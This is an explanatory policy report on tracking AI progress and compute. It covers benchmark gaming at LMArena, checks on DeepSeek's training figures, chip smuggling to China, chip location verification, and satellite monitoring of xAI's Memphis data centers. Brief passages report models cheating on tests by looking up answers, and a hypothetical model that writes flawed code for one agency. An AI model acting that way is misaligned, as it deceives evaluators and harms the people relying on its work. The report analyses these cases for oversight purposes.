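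Both can be right, because a model can match Mythos Preview at one dangerous task and still be weaker across a range of hacking tests. For a government worried about attacks on hospitals, the single task may matter more than the average. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think Chinese models are unsafe, but CAISI tested GLM-5.3 separately and also found it the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

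A high score also doesn't show how a company reached it. The House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect huge numbers of answers from American models, then trained their own models on those answers. A company that depends on this might follow closely behind the leaders without being able to overtake them, and benchmark scores wouldn't distinguish its model from one developed unaided.

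### Checking DeepSeek's arithmetic

Test scores can't show how much computing power a model took to train, but a developer's own figures sometimes can. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives unusually complete figures for DeepSeek-V3, which preceded the DeepSeek models CAISI tested in 2025.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Two operations go into the model's prediction and four into correcting its parameters afterward. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is:

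6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a thirtieth of the old American reporting threshold and a third of the European one.

DeepSeek also reported that pre-training took 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is about 9.6 billion seconds, so each chip averaged:

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (9.6 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second

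At 16-bit precision, an H800 can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. The chips therefore ran at about 35% of their maximum, a normal rate for a large training run. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth as many hours, the chips would have had to run faster than they can. DeepSeek also said it used 2,048 chips for under two months, which is consistent with the claimed hours, since that many chips would have needed 54 days.

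DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which doubles the chips' maximum speed. The chips ran at only 17% of that maximum. This is lower than usual but plausible, because 8-bit training was new and the H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100.

The figures agree, but only one of the company's numbers is easy to verify. Anyone can count DeepSeek-V3's parameters by downloading it, but outsiders have no way to count the training tokens or GPU-hours. A run of this size at anywhere between 20% and 60% of the chips' maximum 16-bit speed would have taken between 1.5 million and 4.6 million GPU-hours, and any figure in that range would have passed the check. A company that wanted to hide half of its training could report half the tokens and half the hours and still pass. It would be caught only if the model seemed too good for so little training.

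The calculation also covers only one training run. DeepSeek valued the chip time at $5.6 million, including later stages of training. Many news reports treated this as the cost of building the model, although the company had stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. That work could have used several times as much computing power as the final run. The calculation wouldn't reveal this, or whether DeepSeek had chips it wasn't supposed to have. A developer that trains on answers from another company's model also benefits from that model's training run, which doesn't appear in the developer's own figures.

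Even this isn't always possible for more recent Chinese models. NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 to its customers, lists the size of the model's training text as undisclosed. Analysts know that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but without the number of tokens they can only guess at the total training compute.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

DeepSeek's choice of flattering benchmarks was ordinary marketing. In April 2025 the American company Meta went further.

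The case involved LMArena, a popular website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by converting these votes into scores on a scale like CAISI's, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

Meta released two models from its open-weight Llama 4 family on April 5 and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, second to a Google model. But LMArena had ranked an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation. It wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, which voters liked. A few days later, LMArena added the version that people could download, and it ranked 32nd.

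Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and a spokesperson said the company tried all kinds of custom variants. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customization clearer and that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The site changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers for themselves.

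Meta was also rumored to have trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the company's work on generative AI, called this "simply not true" and attributed users' mixed results to software that still needed fixing. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was on poor terms with Meta's new AI leadership, but his account fits what happened on LMArena.

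Three weeks after Llama 4's release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem extended beyond Meta, because LMArena let some companies test many unannounced models and publish only the scores they liked. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before the release.

Private testing can raise a score even if every variant is equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a score that is off by about 10 points in either direction because of who happened to vote. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high. Near the top of a crowded leaderboard, 20 points can move a model up several places.

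Developers can use visitors' requests for training. Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all this data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. They then trained a small model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of requests from the site from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model did not improve in the same way on a test of general knowledge, so most of the gain was specific to the leaderboard.

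LMArena disputed much of this. It said that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that the simulated gains from picking the best variant were far larger than real ones. It also saw no point in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. Its best argument is that votes keep coming in after a release, so a score that was high by luck falls toward the model's true level. But this correction happens only if the company releases the model it tested, which Meta had not done.

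Meta wanted a high score, but a developer facing a government threshold for hacking ability might want a low one. It could use the same method, trying 27 versions of a model on a public hacking test, submitting the one that did worst and keeping the best for its own engineers. Officials who rely on test results need to know how many versions a company tried and whether the tested version is the one in use.

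### Leaked questions and secret tests

A developer can also get a misleading score by accident. Companies train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. This overlap, which researchers call contamination, can let a model repeat answers it couldn't have worked out.

One way to detect whether a model has seen a test's questions in training is to write a new, equally hard test and compare the scores. Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI did this in 2024 with school arithmetic, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, and models that could more easily reproduce the old questions tended to drop more. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, so although they may have seen the old questions too, they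 could also solve new ones.

CAISI's PortBench serves a similar purpose. Models have to rewrite a program in another programming language, and the center keeps the tasks secret. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

A much lower score on PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified does not prove contamination. DeepSeek V4 dropped 30 points, from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with nearly the same public score, dropped 32. PortBench seems to be harder in ways that especially affect smaller or weaker models, wherever they come from. To show that a given developer had trained on the test, CAISI would need a secret version of SWE-Bench with new problems of the same kind.

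Models can also cheat during a test, as OpenAI's models did when they looked for answers at Hugging Face. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating in a milder way. A tester who looks only at the score will credit the model with an ability it may not have. To catch cheating, testers have to read what the model did, or have another model read it, which takes longer than scoring the answers.

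Secret tests are the best defense against leaked questions and tuning for a known benchmark. They are easiest to keep secret when the model is open-weight, because the government can run it on servers it controls and the developer never sees the questions. A closed model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, so each test exposes its questions unless the two sides agree that none will be kept. The British and American testers ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 before its weights came out, citing how Moonshot hosted it. They may have been unwilling to send secret tasks to a Chinese company.

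Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether PortBench is fair, and a center under political pressure to show that American AI dominates could choose tests that give that result. The center could reduce suspicion by publishing old questions whenever it replaces them. It has to replace them anyway, since Mythos Preview already scores 80% on PortBench.

Better benchmark questions won't reveal every problem. The House committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A model that wrote secure code for most people but flawed code for one government agency would pass every test described here, unless the testers posed as that agency.

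### How late the scores arrive

Public benchmarks cover almost only released models. They have still covered Chinese developers fairly well, because the leading companies have released the weights of their best models. That could change, as the House committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. If it did, American testers would be able to see less of Chinese models just as those models became more worrying.

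The government has been reasonably quick once a model is out. It took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and a week to assess Kimi K3, though the Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking and based its overall estimate on a single benchmark. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safeguards, as Axios reported in August, so CAISI's results came 34 days after the announcement and about 20 days after the weights were due. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of any major release. That is enough time to run a few automated tests, but hardly enough to find the best a model can do. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so a rough assessment in three days may be more useful to people defending networks than a good one in three weeks.

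The longer delay comes before release. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by late February 2026, according to its system card. Anthropic announced the model in April and published its own scores, but gave access only to selected organizations. CAISI published its scores for the model on July 8, as a comparison in the report on GLM-5.2. The public waited about six weeks for Anthropic's scores and more than four months for CAISI's. As of August, Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2, so that model may never appear on a public benchmark.

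For released models, a delay of one to four months seems a fair estimate, though it rests on very few cases. METR found that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, with a four-month delay, officials relying on public scores could be seeing models that handle tasks half as long as the company's internal models can.

The delay also distorts comparisons between countries. If an American company keeps its best model to itself, the gap between American and Chinese models looks narrower on public benchmarks than it is, and if a Chinese company does the same, the gap looks wider.

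## Counting AI chips: sales, export licenses and smuggling to China

AI developers have to buy or rent chips months before they have a finished model to benchmark. Chip purchases leave records in company accounts, customs data and license applications, which officials can use to estimate who has the means to train a frontier model. This works to some extent even for China, whose companies don't have to answer the American government's questions.

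### From design to data center

Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's new AI computing power, but it only designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the chips by printing the designs onto silicon with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on one base. Server makers build the finished chips into computers, many of which cloud companies buy and rent out.

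| Step | Main companies | Records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Quarterly accounts, statements to investors |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Orders for silicon wafers |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Supply contracts, company accounts |
| Packaging | TSMC | Bookings of packaging capacity |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell and others | Invoices, serial numbers, customs declarations, export licenses |
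| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | Capital spending, power capacity, rental contracts |

Counting AI chips is feasible because few companies carry out the early steps of production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that no other company packages them at a comparable scale. A government with access to a handful of factories could count nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China.

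Each step can also be checked against the others. Each chip needs a known amount of memory and packaging, so if TSMC packaged ten million chips and the designers reported selling eight million, the other two million would need to be explained. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of this kind for four leading designers. The order books are private, so outsiders have to start from published accounts.

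### Turning revenue into chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI takes the revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. In the year to January 2025, that revenue was $102.3 billion. Roughly 97% of it came from hardware, and about 80% of that from Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. At an average price of $28,200:

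0.97 × 0.80 × $102.3 billion ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips

Epoch AI's full model gives an estimate of about 2.7 million chips for calendar 2024. The main uncertainty is the price per chip, which Epoch AI puts between $25,000 and $32,000. Changing the price alone from the low end of that range to the high end lowers the estimate from 3.2 million to 2.5 million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025, while the model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The totals nearly match, but the model counted fewer Blackwells, each of which has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model's estimate of total computing power was about 850,000 H100-equivalents too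 low.

Estimates for the other designers are less certain. Google doesn't disclose how many of its own chips, called TPUs, it acquires, so Epoch AI infers the number from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. It relies on other analysts' estimates for Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the ranges extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and Amazon's figures are the least certain.

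### A balance for the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to count the chips sold, subtract those with a known owner, and examine the rest. By the end of 2025, the chip designers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to seven companies outside China. The table breaks that figure down using Epoch AI's estimate that the five largest owners had 71% of the total.

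| | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20.2 million |
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million |
| Owned by CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| Owned by xAI | 0.55 million |
| Owned by Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.1 million |
| Left over | 3.4 million |

Most of the leftover chips belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects in countries such as France and Canada, and firms like Tesla, which had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

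The remainder is uncertain because Epoch AI estimates the big companies' purchases from Nvidia mainly as percentages of Nvidia's sales, without seeing their invoices. It would grow to 4.4 million if the five largest owners had 66% of the total instead of 71%, and shrink to 2.4 million if they had 76%. A government could narrow this range by obtaining invoices from the buyer and seller in each sale, which a research group can't do.

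Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the total. Most of these chips probably belong to companies already in the table, so subtracting them as well would count most of them twice. For the other 17 million, public records may list an owner but not a building.

The stock has also grown a lot since then. Designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that quarterly sales grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, designers would have sold another 22 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all previous years combined. A 5% error in the total now amounts to twice as many chips as it did in December.

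### China's legal chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, but the Commerce Department restricted those too, the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. The department lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but by then China was discouraging purchases, and China later restricted H20 imports itself.

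The US government has since granted licenses for the H200, a much stronger chip, though Nvidia had not shipped any under them by January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* notes that, under the licensing policy, exports to China must not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Congress may tighten the rules again. In late November it was considering bills on Blackwell chips and on tracking, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

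Supporters of licensed sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Opponents answer that each chip adds to what those developers can train. Licensing helps with monitoring because applicants name the buyer and the quantity, whereas a ban pushes some buyers toward sellers who don't record this information. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of AI chips in China in the three months after the H20 ban. I wouldn't license a sale just to get this information, but anyone judging a ban should count losing it as a drawback.

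Chinese companies had 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They had bought about 400,000 of these from Nvidia through official channels. Most of the rest came from Huawei, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

That gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total. Epoch AI's newer estimate from customs records puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made there. Smuggling may explain some of the gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the customs estimate covers a different period and counts chips by where they ended up rather than who owns them.

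### Estimating what nobody declares

In the best-known estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) concluded that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. On those figures, smuggled chips would account for between 1% and 30% of China's computing power for inference (running finished models).

The range is so wide because the method multiplies two very uncertain numbers. Epoch AI describes the inputs as 38 to 150 sellers in China, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of the ends of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives about 118,000 chips a year, close to the CNAS median. Multiplying the two lowest values gives fewer than 8,000, and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million.

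Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended this calculation to 2025 and added a second one that starts from the exporting side. The second calculation adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, or that have gone missing, for a total of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduces that total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is about a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

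Suppose that 130,000 of the listed H100-equivalents did reach China. Then:

130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

This is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 530,000 from the exporting side. If authorities and journalists detect 80% of smuggling, the estimate falls to about 160,000, and if they detect 10%, it rises to 1.3 million. Nobody has good evidence for any of these detection rates. Epoch AI combined both calculations to reach an estimate of 660,000.

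| Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range for both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 103,000 | | | |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale calculation from CNAS.

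Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips came from smaller buyers, since most seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. If so, the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 accounts for about a fifth of the 3.4 million left over in the balance, and the low and high estimates account for under a tenth and almost half. The balance can't narrow this range, because the 850,000 discrepancy in Nvidia's sales alone is larger than the median estimate.

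### Which records failed

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The larger is a 2026 indictment accusing several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a company that the indictment calls Company-1. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained around 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and alleges that most of Company-1's orders also went there. No court had ruled on these allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate.

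The sales records in such a case can be accurate but misleading because they name only the first buyer. According to the indictment, Company-1 could neither store nor use the number of servers it bought. Comparing its purchases with its electricity supply would have exposed that. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, 80,000 chips, half of them Blackwells, need around 140 megawatts before cooling. A licensing officer could ask any large buyer to show where it has enough power to run its chips.

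Officials seem to have had suspicions early. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment that made the matter public. Anyone relying on court records therefore learns about smuggling much later than the government does.

The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and amounts to a chip balance for a single company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections found servers equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

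Inspections can fail as well. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines before inspectors arrived, so that the labels matched the inspectors' list but the hardware did not. Inspectors learn more by connecting to a machine and running a test on it than by reading its label.

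The other prosecutions are far smaller. In a 2025 case against a company called Hao Global, a plea deal covered 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, and a Florida case that year concerned 400 older A100s. Catching a repeat offender can reveal a lot of past trade, but the known cases are a poor sample because they exclude the smugglers who are best at avoiding attention.

Nvidia says it followed the rules. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). What the company knew, and when, is still in dispute. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino 2026) describes a Republican senator's demand for Commerce Department letters that would show what the department had told Nvidia. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary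 Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to far more chips, about 50,000 Hopper chips in all, including around 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China. That June, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls.

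Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek didn't answer Reuters' questions. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and considered it far-fetched, but that it pursued any tip it received.

The two accounts are largely compatible. The official was describing the chips DeepSeek had, while Nvidia was describing the chips DeepSeek used, and a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. V3's 54 days of pre-training would have taken just over two days if the work had been spread evenly over 50,000 similar chips. The finished model would look the same either way, so its published training figures can't show how many chips DeepSeek owned. Investigators would need the company's purchase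 records or an account from someone who had been inside its facilities.

### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification would replace the paper trail with a measurement. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be farther away than:

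200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, that is good evidence that the chip isn't in mainland China. The owner reveals only the chip's rough location, not what the chip is being used for.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify the secret key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could use a small device in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They think existing chips probably need better protection against tampering, and they suggest physical inspections and cameras as a low-tech alternative. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may be in China, switched off or broken. Still, if 50,000 of one customer's chips stopped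 replying in the same quarter, inspectors would have reason to check that customer first.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require such a mechanism on exported AI chips. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. By mid-November, the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

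The industry opposes the bill on the grounds that nobody has tried this at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and a physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could of course do it. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Even if the technology works, foreign customers may hesitate to buy a chip that reports to the American government when a competitor's chip doesn't.

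A different criticism is that the bill requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of location signals, and that a buyer who knows the inspection date can prepare for it. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but Allen's example of the copied serial numbers supports the point. Newsroom America also lists company attestations as an option. These would add the least, since a smuggler who has already lied to the seller will also sign a false attestation.

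The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If sales keep growing at their recent rate, more computing power will be sold during that year than in all the years before it. The quoted text covers exported chips, so a chip that a smuggler buys inside the United States might not have the mechanism.

I think location signals are worth requiring, mainly because they would help inspectors decide where to look. They would be a poor substitute for inspections and can't help with chips that Huawei makes.

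### Rented, homemade and uncounted

Chip ownership doesn't reliably show who is training frontier models, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A count of owners attributes their computing power to Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates who uses the chips, based on power capacity, financial filings and analysts' figures.

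| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

OpenAI's range is fairly narrow because the company has disclosed its total power capacity each year. Google DeepMind's is wide because Google also uses its chips for search, advertising and cloud customers, and outsiders can't see how it divides them.

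Chinese companies can also rent American chips. Epoch AI wrote in April that renting them in data centers outside China was generally legal, subject to sanctions checks and limits on use. Rented chips never enter China and don't appear in any of the smuggling estimates. The cloud company knows who its customers are and how many chips each one rents, but the American government has no routine way to find out. The Commerce Department never finished the rule on foreign cloud customers that Biden had ordered.

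Chips made for the designer's own use are almost as hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that Google had between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents of TPUs at the end of 2025. The difference of 1.4 million is more than the entire stock that Chinese companies had acquired legally. The problem is growing, because Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

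Huawei's chips don't appear in American export license records or Nvidia's accounts. Customs records miss those that stay in China, so estimates depend on what analysts know about Huawei's production. Similarly, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound because China's infrastructure is opaque. Counting in H100-equivalents may also overstate Huawei's computing power, since the unit measures a chip's rated speed rather than how well it performs in practice.

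### Early, but only about means

Companies publish their accounts weeks after a quarter ends, and the accounts can miss the newest hardware. Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips by October 2026, but Epoch AI found no Rubin sales in the company's latest accounts at that time, which covered the quarter ending in July. Monthly customs data come somewhat sooner. License applications come before the sale, but only officials see them.

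Even a late sales figure can give useful warning, because buyers have to install the chips and train a model on them. In early 2025, CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips into service. Epoch AI estimates that it took only about five weeks by the end of that year. A quarterly report may therefore arrive after the chips are running, but usually before a model trained on them is finished.

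A count of the chips doesn't show how they will be used. Smugglers may have brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China. Running together at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, these chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in four and a half days. But one dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a buyer with 300 H100s would need 26 years for the same run.

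## Finding data centers from open sources: Colossus in Memphis

Sales records can show who owns a chip without showing where it is, so researchers look for the building that houses it. Tens of thousands of AI chips need a large hall, as much power as a town, and cooling machinery. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, and it appears in satellite images, local government permits, and neighbors' complaints. Open-source intelligence is the term for conclusions drawn from material that anyone can lawfully obtain.

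Colossus, a pair of data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the AI sites that outsiders have documented most closely. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built both quickly.

### Thirty-five turbines

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the first site on June 5, 2024, with few details. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of work to six weeks earlier, on April 24, when a new road appeared beside a former Electrolux factory. By September 2, 131 days after the road appeared, the factory held 100,000 H100s, which made it the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of.

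Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. xAI saved time by reusing an existing building. A government that checked images of Memphis twice a year could have missed the entire conversion.

In July 2024, the local utility marked up a satellite image to show an 8-megawatt substation beside the factory and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. The larger substation could power between 80,000 and 110,000 H100s, depending on how much of the electricity went to cooling. Anyone who did this calculation in July would have had a good idea of the cluster's size almost two months before xAI finished installing it.

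Permits were much less helpful. xAI needed more power than the grid could supply, so it brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents groups opposed to the turbines, asked the county for the permits in August 2024 and learned that there were none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs SELC commissioned that April showed 35, according to its timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

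The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. Neither an ordinary photograph nor a calculation of the site's power needs could confirm or refute that. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of the site's computing equipment at 278 megawatts that spring, or about 390 with cooling. The grid supplied 150. The 35 turbines could generate 421 megawatts, about 12 each, so 15 of them would have brought the total to 330. That is less than 390, but data centers typically use only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, and 330 would have covered that.

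The center then commissioned thermal photographs, which showed that at least 33 turbines were hot, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. After civil rights groups threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines it had no permit for. The county approved 15 turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

An official who relied on the permit file would have known of no turbines in 2024 and fewer than half of them in early 2025. The missing permits don't prove that xAI was hiding anything, because the county had maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit. The Environmental Protection Agency rejected that position only in January 2026.

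### The gigawatt at Colossus 2

xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis site in another state. In July 2025 an affiliate called MZX Tech bought the site of a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the border. Medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the data center, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. A search of Tennessee's permits for xAI's name would have missed the plant twice over.

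Satellite images revealed the turbines at Southaven before permit records did. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes several turbines in place on September 8, 2025, and connected by October 19. Neighbors began to complain about the noise in November. xAI applied for an air permit for 41 turbines in January 2026, about three months after the first ones were connected, although permits are supposed to come before the equipment. Mississippi approved the permit in March. In April the NAACP sued, alleging that the company was running 27 turbines without a permit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*.

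The images also conflicted with xAI's claims about the data center itself. In January 2026 the company advertised Colossus 2 as the first AI site to use a gigawatt of power, with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI's analysts counted the cooling equipment and found enough for about 350 megawatts, too little to run that many chips at full power even in winter. The analysts expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

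That forecast held up well. Epoch AI now puts the computing equipment at 490 megawatts on April 6 and 946 on June 15. With cooling and other overheads, the site would have passed a gigawatt between those dates. Even in June, it had about 440,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's previous forecast, from November 2025, was too early. It expected a gigawatt by February, which matched xAI's own plan to build the site in 12 months.

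SpaceX later gave chip counts and power for Colossus 2 in its S-1. The first cluster had about 110,000 chips and used 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's entry for that cluster, 239 megawatts, is SpaceX's figure plus 14% for networking and other equipment, so the close match between the two doesn't test satellite analysis. A fairer test is to compare SpaceX's figure with the image from September 8, which shows 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts.

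Companies elsewhere also announce progress before it happens. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its site in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days before the announcement shows unfinished foundations, and the federation's analyst found the steel only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In October 2024 it promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but it later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

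### From cooling fans to chips

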